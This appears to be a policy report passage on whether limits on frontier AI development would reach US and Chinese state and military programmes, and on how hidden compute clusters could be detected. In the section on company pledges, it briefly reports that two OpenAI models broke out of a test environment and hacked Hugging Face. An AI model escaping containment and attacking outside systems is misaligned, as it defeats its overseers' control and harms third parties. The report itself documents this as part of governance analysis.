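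The announcement came without a timetable or a finished set of rules, so it is unclear whether the army would be covered, and an American official would be unwise to assume either answer. Unlike a ministry's measures, a national law could bind the army, but only if the Communist Party leadership wanted it to.

### The case for the exemptions, and against them

Often the body that wrote the rule had no power over the military. The EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act's preamble gives this as a reason for the exclusion. The Council of Europe's Statute excludes national defence from its remit. California has no authority over the NSA. In each case, trying to cover military AI would probably have led to a lawsuit or a treaty that few governments would sign. SecurityWeek, which is otherwise critical of the caveats in the Council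 of Europe's AI convention, accepts that such exclusions are needed to satisfy many national signatories.

This explains the existing texts well, but it would not justify leaving the military out of future ones. Congress can legislate for the Pentagon, the Chinese leadership controls its army, and both governments can make treaties that bind their own armed forces, so an AI agreement between the United States and China would leave out the military only if the two governments chose to.

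Secrecy is a more serious reason for the exemption. A public report on a model built to break into foreign networks would help its targets prepare. The AI Act's preamble refers to the "operational needs" of national security work, and an intelligence service would understandably not want a market regulator reading its files. But SB 53 lets a developer withhold secrets from the public while still requiring it to record them. Instead of exempting its agencies entirely, a government could apply a similar rule to them and require them to send the full version to a cleared inspector or a legislative committee. That would not reassure a foreign government, which would see only the redacted version, so an international limit would also need some form of verification.

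The AI Act also describes public international law as a better framework for AI used in war, particularly where lethal force is involved. That is reasonable for decisions about targets, which the law of armed conflict already governs. But that law doesn't limit how large a model an army may train, so it can't replace a limit on development.

Another argument for exempting armies from AI limits is military need. A government that capped its own army's AI while its rival carried on might fall behind, so no defence minister would volunteer to do it. This argument has force against a one-sided cap but is much weaker against a mutual one, because exempting both armies would preserve the competition that each side fears.

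Human rights lawyers object mainly to the breadth of the European exemptions. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act's exclusion conflicts with a 2020 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, which confined the national security exception to purely governmental activity. On that view, EU law applies once a state involves private companies in a field that EU law touches, but the Act's exclusion covers those companies too. Member states have no common definition of national security, and critics fear that governments will stretch the term to cover areas such as border control.

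Babická and Giacomin also object that the convention's blanket exemption avoids case-by-case review. The European Court of Human Rights usually examines whether a particular restriction on a right is lawful, necessary and proportionate, even when a state pleads national security. They concede that the court has been inconsistent about how much room it gives governments, and that human rights law still applies to the exempt work. Despite the exemption, they want states to apply the convention to research and defence as far as possible.

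The exclusion in the AI Act may matter less than its critics fear. Vogiatzoglou points out that security agencies may lack the money and skills to build AI systems without industry, and that suppliers may not find it profitable to make a separate version just to avoid the Act. This is at least partly right for frontier models, since a company that sells the same model to the public and to an army takes on the Act's model duties because of the public sales. But the argument depends on agencies continuing to buy the models that companies sell to everyone else. Under a strict cap on commercial training, those models might no longer be the strongest available, and an agency with the money would have a new reason to build its own.

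### What companies have promised

Companies have also made their own promises, which they can rewrite. OpenAI's safety policy defines a "critical" level of risk at which it has pledged to pause development until it can build better controls. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan writes that several outside experts thought this might have crossed the critical threshold, but that OpenAI had not confirmed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training. It is unclear from this whether OpenAI was carrying out its pledge or had simply decided that a pause was sensible.

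In 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause unilaterally in some circumstances. That June it published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark about AI systems that develop their own successors. The essay does not discuss the withdrawal, but it explains why the company sees limited value in pausing alone. Favaro and Clark write that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in front.

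Favaro and Clark think the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. They say Anthropic would expect to take part if the other developers "at or near the frontier" stopped too and everyone could verify it. Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions. Somebody would have to decide what triggers the pause, what ends it, and who settles disputes. They consider verification harder than it was for nuclear missiles, because training runs are easier to hide than silos and use general-purpose equipment.

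It is unclear whether Anthropic's condition covers state laboratories. It would presumably include one already at the frontier. But a ministry a year behind would not be among the developers who had to stop, and a long pause would let it catch up. Favaro and Clark want safeguards against a bad actor who uses a slowdown "to jump ahead in secret", but an exempt programme could get ahead openly.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

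*Pacing the Frontier*, a few short paragraphs published on 28 July 2026, asks only that Washington back international work on the technical and institutional means "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they want only the ability to pause later.

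The published totals differ because people kept signing. A copy of the list from the first day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, and the blogger Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with its wording.

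Support for the statement varied by company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reports a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn. By then, about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was notably absent. Senior staff signed at much higher rates, so the percentages probably understate the statement's weight inside the companies.

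Some critics saw the statement as a step towards international tyranny. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, thought it much too mild. He objected that phrases like "emerging risks" could mean anything from a few hacked companies to the end of humanity. thezvi thought the vagueness was deliberate and necessary to get so many people to sign.

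The statement is equally vague about states, and doesn't mention armies, intelligence agencies or government laboratories. It describes countries as competitors, under the same pressure as companies not to slow down alone. The request doesn't exclude state projects, and tools for pacing the whole frontier could in principle apply to a government laboratory that reached the frontier. One signatory, Dean Ball of OpenAI, suggested that the United States and China would be enough to start with. Another, Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

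But the signatories work for companies and cannot commit governments. They also propose to build on existing work to monitor "frontier model releases", which would be a poor starting point for finding state programmes, because an intelligence agency that trains a model for its own analysts has no reason to release it.

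## What AI programmes do the US and Chinese security services have?

An army or intelligence agency can use a model that a company built, adapt one to its own work, or train a new frontier model itself. Public documents show American and Chinese agencies using and adapting models on a large scale, but none shows a state body in either country training a frontier model from scratch. The lack of such documents is stronger evidence about the United States, where officials have told reporters that their agencies lack the chips to run the newest commercial models. Much of what outsiders know about the Chinese army's AI comes from contracts that the army chose to publish.

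### Commercial models on American military networks

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototype AI tools for combat, intelligence, logistics and automated decision-making, and every contract provides for the company and the military to share information with each other. This is closer to commissioning new software than to buying an existing product, but a prototype tool is well short of a new frontier model for the military's own use.

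In May 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that the networks are rated Impact Level 6, for information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7, for highly restricted data.

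The department also runs GenAI.mil, a platform for everyday work that more than 1.3 million of its people used in its first five months. Its models are versions of commercial ones tuned for government, so adaptation is documented too, although the details of the tuning are not. The number of users is weak evidence of how useful the platform is. One official told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that GenAI.mil could not build agents or connect to an inbox. The same official reported paying for Claude at home and using it to do four hours of office work in 20 minutes.

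### Too few chips for secret work

The intelligence agencies' main difficulty is hardware. In May 2026 the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy them advanced chips, according to a New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. Congress still had to approve the money. Meanwhile, the administration was moving $800 million from other budgets to buy computing capacity faster.

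US intelligence agencies run most of their classified models on Amazon's cloud, in data centres physically separate from its ordinary ones. The CIA and the NSA could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks because those versions need Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. The chips use a lot of electricity and need special liquid cooling, and the agencies had not budgeted enough in earlier years for buildings that could hold them. Even with the money, they would face a long wait, because a cloud company can't quickly convert a commercial data centre to classified work.

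These details come from unnamed officials. A White House spokesman complained of "unverified claims" but did not say which of them was wrong.

The officials described chips for running and testing models, not for training them. But the same chips can usually do both, so it is worth asking how large a model $9 billion could train. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a study for Epoch AI, put the performance of an H100 at about 22 billion operations per second for each dollar spent, and assumed that a training run would achieve 40 per cent of that. A rough estimate follows:

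$9 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second per dollar × 0.4 × 100 days ≈ 7 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about seven times the cap in the opening case. The real figure could be lower, because some of the money is for buildings and cooling and several agencies would share the chips. It could also be higher, because newer chips do more per dollar. Either way, the purchase would give the agencies enough hardware for a run above the cap, but they would still lack the years of experiments that companies do before a final run.

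More classified computing capacity is planned. In July 2026 CoreWeave, which rents chips to the largest AI laboratories, agreed with the defence contractor Leidos to run its cloud inside sealed government-accredited facilities. Constantin (2026) writes in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the constraint is clearance rather than chips. This is consistent with the account of a chip shortage, because the agencies lack chips inside accredited buildings.

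At least one US agency has its own AI hardware. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, has built a cluster of AI chips called the Ultra Dense Environment, according to Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says*. The cluster's stated purpose is testing and experimenting with models, and its size is not public.

### What NSPM-11 orders

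President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. The memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI wherever they can. If security or mission needs make a commercial product unsuitable, agencies may customise one or "develop AI technologies internally".

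That phrase is the clearest public permission for an exempt programme in the United States. It sets no limit on size, so it would cover anything from a small program that sorts photographs to a frontier model. But the policy is to buy, with this permission as a fallback, and its existence does not show that anyone has used it.

Several of the memorandum's orders would help an agency that wanted to train its own models:

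- Within 90 days, officials were to plan how every security agency would get enough advanced computing, including new high-security AI facilities and a test range.
- Within 120 days, the military, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department were to start exchanging data and models with one another.
- Agencies were to use special pay and hiring powers to recruit AI staff, and to set up a reserve of outside experts who could be called on when needed.
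- The energy secretary was to develop national security uses of AI through the department's Genesis Mission.

An agency that only wanted to run other people's models would need much the same things. The White House's summary of the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, says the new facilities are meant "to run future AI systems at scale", which suggests running models more than training them. The memorandum also called for a classified annex by early September, and a foreign government can only guess whether it authorises a training programme.

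Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, reads NSPM-11 as a way of managing the government's dependence on the leading AI laboratories. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he writes that the United States is among the biggest customers of a technology it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". On his account, the government can't outbuild the laboratories, so it offers them contracts and help with security, buys from several at once, and insists that none of them can switch off a system in use. His co-author, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change from the Biden memorandum that NSPM-11 replaced.

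Nguyen's view deserves weight because he led the adoption of AI inside the agencies. But it describes 2026, when companies were free to keep improving their models and the government had little reason to compete with them.

### What the NSA gets from testing

Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) points out that under the June 2026 executive order, a developer can decline to hand over a model early but can't refuse the NSA's assessment of how well the model can hack, and that the NSA need not tell the developer the result.

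The NSA wants to use AI models as well as test them. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He did not name any company or say whether the agency had received an unreleased model. Officials say the agency is already experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

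Kosiba did not say what kind of access the NSA has to each model. If the agency uses a model through the company's own service, the company holds the weights and can cut the agency off. If the model runs inside a government system, a later limit on companies would not stop it from running there.

### How large could a government project be?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence its top recommendation. The Energy Department has also compared AI to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. There is no public sign that the US government has started a programme like the one the commission recommended.

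Berg and Ho estimated how large a US government AI project could be by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would pool the private sector's AI chips and spend about $244 billion a year, roughly the same share of national income as the Apollo moon programme at its peak. They checked the result against the growth in Nvidia's sales. The project would have computing power equivalent to about 27 million Nvidia H100 chips, more than fifteen times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations. It would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, which they thought the government could find by giving the project first claim on planned gas plants.

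The estimate is an upper limit, not a forecast. Berg and Ho note that a war over Taiwan might cut off the supply of chips, and that preparing for such a large run takes time, however much money is available. The $9 billion the agencies requested is also less than four per cent of a single year's spending in the scenario.

Berg and Ho's project assumes that chips would be pooled, nearly all of them from companies. This is the important assumption for a company-only limit. They estimate that putting existing chips under one organisation would by itself give the largest project four or five times as much computing power. A cap on company training would make pooling easier, because companies would have spare chips and a reason to rent them to the only customer still allowed to do large training runs.

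### What the Chinese army buys

The best public evidence on China is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) awarded in 2023 and 2024, and closely examines the 338 organisations that won at least two.

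| Finding | Figure |
|---|---|
| Organisations that won at least one contract | 1,560 |
| Contracts with a published value | 2,090 |
| Total published value | $535.5 million |
| Share of the 338 repeat winners that reported no state ownership | Nearly three-quarters |
| Contracts those firms won | 764 |
| State-owned firms or defence-linked research bodies among the top fifteen winners | 11 |

The average contract with a published value was worth about $256,000, which might buy a piece of software or a few machines but is far too little for a frontier model. If the army had spent the entire $535.5 million on H100s, the chips could have performed about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in a hundred days, by the calculation used for the American request. That is less than half the cap. But the money also went on autonomous vehicles, virtual reality, logistics systems and robots, which the study counts along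 with language models.

The published contracts therefore contain no sign of a frontier training programme, but a secret one would be unlikely to appear in a public notice. McFaul and colleagues exclude classified contracts and say their figures almost certainly understate what the army buys. The notices also suggest how companies get into secret work, because a firm that does well on a public contract can gain access to invitation-only contracts.

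Another CSET study examined thousands of the army's requests for bids from the same two years. According to The Decoder, many set short deadlines for quick, fairly cheap trials, and some sought systems to predict social unrest or manipulate an adversary's perceptions. This looks like an army trying out whatever is available rather than committing everything to a single giant model, though a secret project could exist alongside the small ones.

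The PLA also adapts open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. One private company with clearance for classified projects has won some of its largest contracts for integrating models from DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory. No supplier can take back weights that the PLA has already copied, so the PLA has the continued access that the Pentagon has had to negotiate for.

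Military-civil fusion is the policy behind much of this. Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to his defence plans. It encourages civilian companies and universities to supply the army, partly to put pressure on inefficient state arms makers. Firms that adapt their products for military use receive subsidies and tax breaks. The contract data show that many private firms want the business. Among repeat winners, private firms took more contracts than either state-owned firms or research institutions, though state-owned firms and defence-linked institutes make up most of the biggest individual winners. The data do not support the claim, sometimes made in American discussions of the policy, that every Chinese company works for the army. McFaul and colleagues are unsure whether the policy caused the private firms' success.

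### State laboratories and universities

China has many research bodies that a limit on companies might miss. The army's leading AI suppliers include the universities known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, which are close to the arms industry, and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They also include state-owned conglomerates such as China Electronics Technology Group and the arms maker NORINCO.

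It is unclear whether a state-owned arms maker counts as a "commercial developer", because it is a company that sells products but does much of its work for the army. If an agreement did not settle this, Beijing could classify such a firm however it liked, much as India decided for itself which of its reactors were civilian. The United States has a smaller version of this problem, because private contractors run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories.

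The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is the best-known state-backed laboratory trying to build general intelligence. The city government and the science ministry supported its founding in 2020. Its director, Zhu Songchun, told senior officials that the work was as important as China's early nuclear weapons and satellite programmes. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* cites BIGAI in arguing that general intelligence is now a top priority in the Communist Party's technology planning.

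But an earlier study by CSET found that BIGAI had deliberately avoided very large language models in favour of methods that learn from little data and draw on brain science. Unless that has changed, a cap on training compute would barely affect BIGAI even if it applied to the institute. BIGAI's existence shows that the Chinese state will fund research on general intelligence outside companies, but it isn't evidence either way on whether the army is training a frontier model.

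### The Beijing Military City claim

The most specific public claim about a hidden Chinese programme concerns a military complex southwest of Beijing. It began with a *Financial Times* report in January 2025 about a building site of at least 1,500 acres, roughly ten times the size of the Pentagon. American officials thought the site would be a wartime command centre with bunkers for China's leaders, according to AsiaNews' *A military command centre 10 times larger than the Pentagon* (2025). Satellite images showed deep excavations, and guards turned *Financial Times* reporters away.

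Dennis Wilder, a former head of China analysis at the CIA, told the newspaper that an underground command bunker, "if confirmed", would suggest that Beijing wanted to be able to fight a nuclear war. Defense Mirror's *China Building New Military Command Center* repeats his comment. The explanation is plausible partly because China already has such bunkers. Asia Times notes that in 2017 Chinese state television discussed the army's command headquarters in the hills southwest of the capital.

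Joe Webster of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, later linked the complex to AI. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* argues that it could hide a huge data centre. The site has room to expand, its military purpose would explain the guards, and a nearby lake could supply cooling and partly mask the heat. Webster calls his review preliminary and non-specialist, and says he found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there.

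Webster's points show that the site would suit a data centre, but not that it contains one. A bunker would explain the digging, the guards and the size equally well, and American intelligence expected a bunker. Webster also remarks that Beijing would conceal any evidence of a covert programme, which is true, but it would do so at any guarded site in China, so this doesn't make the site more suspicious than the others. The claim is worth checking, but it is too weak to base a policy on.

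### How far do agencies depend on companies?

If a restraint agreement bound only companies, the American agencies would at first have no better models than those companies had already built. The agencies buy their models from companies, run them on companies' clouds, and rely on companies' engineers to adapt them for military work. A cap that stopped OpenAI and Google from training stronger models would therefore stop the NSA from buying stronger ones.

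The NSA experienced something like this in June 2026, when export controls led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department had classified the models as cyber weapons, which barred the company from providing them to any foreigner, and Anthropic said it couldn't exclude only foreigners (Breaking Defense, 2026). Some NSA analysts then learned they would lose Mythos 5 too, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The agency's network-testing teams had been using Mythos through an Anthropic programme for selected outside organisations, so they had no separate right to it.

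The government's restriction was meant for foreigners, but its own spies also lost access. The loss was partial and short. The NSA may have kept earlier versions under other arrangements, and by 27 June the government had approved the return of some access, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026). A government that can lift a restriction when it becomes inconvenient is not reliably bound by it. An agreement with China that capped only companies would prohibit the government from lifting that cap, but would still allow it to give an agency its own supply of AI.

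The Chinese army's dependence on private firms is harder to judge. The army buys from them and uses DeepSeek's models, so a halt in commercial progress would affect it too. But it can keep any open-weight model it has, and state-owned firms and institutes do much of its technical work. Chips are probably a tighter constraint. The United States bars exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, and a large army programme to train AI models would have to compete with Chinese companies for the remaining supply. A cap on those companies would leave more chips for the army.

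### When Anthropic refused the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best recent example of a state demanding uses of AI that a company prohibits. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

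Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts these events from the later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the new terms by the 27th. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

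Hegseth could have tried to force Anthropic to meet his demand. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) links this demand to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies put government orders first. The Pentagon instead punished Anthropic and bought from its rivals.

Replacing Claude took about half a year. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven, the system that helps choose targets, had switched months earlier to models including OpenAI's and xAI's. Michael, who is not a neutral judge, said some users preferred them. He also admitted that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model. NSPM-11 now requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with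 companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and to make sure that no company can disable or degrade a system the military depends on. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

The courts have split over the Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic, which it labelled a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The company sued in two places as a result. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026) explains that the two rulings don't directly contradict each other because they rest on different legal grounds.

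On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed similar rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

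Meanwhile the NSA, which belongs to the same department, kept using Anthropic's models. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, authorised this in May because chips were scarce and Mythos can run on older ones. Officials were then finishing a contract that left out "any lawful use" and kept the model away from Americans' data. Anthropic therefore got its terms from the state at a time when the state badly wanted its product. But the government gave up little, because the law already restricts the NSA's spying on Americans and officials said the agency was comfortable with the limit.

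The Pentagon could replace Anthropic only because other companies were willing to sell it models of similar quality. If a cap bound every American developer, none of them could offer a model stronger than the cap allowed. The dispute was also about how the military uses a finished model, and Anthropic never refused to train one. It therefore shows how quickly a state can change suppliers and how hard it will press a company that resists, but not how quickly it can do without companies.

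### How a state could carry on

A government could exceed the cap in several ways without breaking a limit that binds only companies. If the limit exempts defence contracts, the simplest way is to commission the work from a company. The Pentagon could pay OpenAI to train a model far above the cap with its existing staff and machines, so the agencies' dependence on companies would not keep them within the cap.

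If the limit covers everything a company trains, the state would have to train models itself. It could rent a commercial cluster and hire engineers whose employers had stopped large training runs. It could also requisition chips, as Berg and Ho imagine, though American companies would probably sue, and the Anthropic case shows that they sometimes win. A Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse. Renting would be quicker than requisition, and much quicker than waiting for classified data centres, but the cloud company's staff would know about the programme, which would be a problem unless the government was willing to run an exempt programme openly.

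Copying is cheaper still. An agency could start from open weights, or from a company's finished model running on the agency's own systems. It could also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. NSPM-11 orders the security agencies to help American companies defend themselves against hostile distillation, so Washington evidently takes the method seriously. Copying gets a state most of the way to the current frontier, but not beyond the best model available to copy. If every company had stopped at the cap, going further would require original research.

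Nguyen's statement that the government cannot replicate the technology matters most here. Agencies lack people who have planned and debugged a very large training run, and money alone doesn't quickly produce a team that can. But those people work for companies now, and a cap would give some of them a reason to move to the agencies. The required scale is also falling, as the Claude models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations show.

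Both states could probably continue developing AI under an agreement that bound only companies, but not immediately. A six-month pause would hold the agencies back almost as much as the companies, because the Pentagon needed about that long to switch from one finished product to another. Over several years the restraint would weaken as classified data centres opened and experienced staff changed employers. The United States would find it easier to get chips, while China would find it easier to make reluctant companies cooperate. A limit meant to last for years would therefore need to cover state programmes from the start, before either government had a reason to build one.

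## Could a hidden AI programme be found, and how much could it achieve?

A government whose AI programme is exempt from an agreement could run it openly. Detection matters only if the government hides the programme anyway, or if an agreement binds governments too and one of them cheats. Other governments then have to find a building full of chips and work out what the chips are doing.

Koopmanschap and Barten split the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from doing banned work, stopping new chips from being diverted, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls. Inspectors can watch a chip in a known building however low the limit is, but a small hidden site looks like any other building.

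### Factory and sales records

Chips are easiest to track when they are new. The industry depends on TSMC and ASML, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, searchers would only have to find the chips that existed when it began.

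Records of who owns existing AI chips are incomplete. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That would be a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

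Researchers can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had identified the buildings housing about 15 per cent of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI's staff map American data centres from satellite images, building permits and local legal documents. Permits for a Chinese military site are unlikely to be public.

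Sales records also can't be used to trace chips that a buyer has secretly passed on. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 in violation of American export controls, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute at the time and a third of China's.

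The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with chips that indictments and news reports describe as having left the legal supply chain, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in total, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each probably sells. The medians are about 530,000 and 700,000 respectively. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling is detected.

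The Chinese state does not necessarily have the smuggled chips. Epoch AI's evidence covers smugglers, brokers and resellers, with little on who ended up using the chips. One broker arranged a $120 million order for a maker of electrical appliances. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so a company that bought them had to hide them from the US government but not from the Chinese government. Some may have gone to the army, but the estimate can't show how many. A state programme could also use chips that nobody smuggled, including Chinese-made ones.

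The smuggling is still a reason to be cautious about relying on sales records. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, American investigators missed most of the smuggling, even though they had legal powers over the exporters and a strong reason to look.

### Heat, electricity and buildings

Data centres turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and satellite images can show the equipment that removes it. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat but fits in roughly 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten note that its cooling towers would look odd on such a small building. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones.

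Smaller sites lack this clue. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In the study behind the 10-megawatt figure, an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four sites is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than the classifier.

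These results are for data centres that nobody was trying to hide. If a government conceals its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but they too can photograph only the outside of a building, and a state can keep them out of its airspace.

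Electricity records are another clue, because a data centre draws power steadily day and night while most commercial buildings do not. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. Investigators would also need access to the records, and a government hiding a data centre would be unlikely to tell its power company to hand them over.

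The site might not use the public grid. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s would need about 130 megawatts. Reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so they think a state might be able to produce that much power covertly. They also warn that methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from other underground facilities, which is the difficulty with the military complex southwest of Beijing.

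A hidden programme will become harder to detect from its electricity use if it can still get new chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the amount of computing chips can do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, the same computing would need about a tenth of the electricity after five years.

### Staff, spies and inspectors

Baker and colleagues regard satellite images and public records as supplements to stronger methods. Their plan has six layers, each a largely independent way of checking compliance, drawn from the literature and interviews with 18 experts.

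| Layer | How it works | Weaknesses that Baker and colleagues identify |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Technical, logistical and security problems; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
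| Sensors | Instruments such as power meters check that declared work adds up to the computing used | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted clusters for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well staff can lie; better lie detectors would be open to abuse |
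| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | More adversarial, and hard for third parties to verify |

Nobody can attach a tap or sensor to an undiscovered cluster, so the hardware layers can help with hidden sites only indirectly, by confirming how many chips are at the declared ones. Baker and colleagues also expect that cheats could get round these layers until engineers make substantial progress. Methods that rely on people need much less preparation, so in the near term a search for a hidden state programme would depend heavily on them.

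Western governments learned what Biopreparat was doing from a defector, and a hidden AI programme would also need staff who understood its purpose. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a programme spread across small sites. It would need tens of thousands of them, each set up and maintained by visiting technicians. The institute argues that a government could never be sure all the technicians would keep quiet. An agreement could encourage them to talk by offering rewards and safe harbour.

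This is a good argument against extreme dispersal, because spreading a programme out to hide it from satellites exposes it to more people. The argument is much weaker against a few guarded sites run by several hundred cleared staff. An offer of safe harbour is also of little use to someone who cannot leave the country.

Signals intelligence might catch orders for equipment, messages between staff or traffic between sites. It is the hardest method to judge from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten decline to estimate the site size at which it stops working, because intelligence agencies' abilities are secret and concealment can suppress the signals.

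MIRI proposes letting the United States and China inspect sites at random or on suspicion. The operators of a hidden data centre could remove the chips before a visit, but would struggle to remove the power supply and cooling plant. Inspectors might then conclude that a large cluster had run there without knowing what it had trained.

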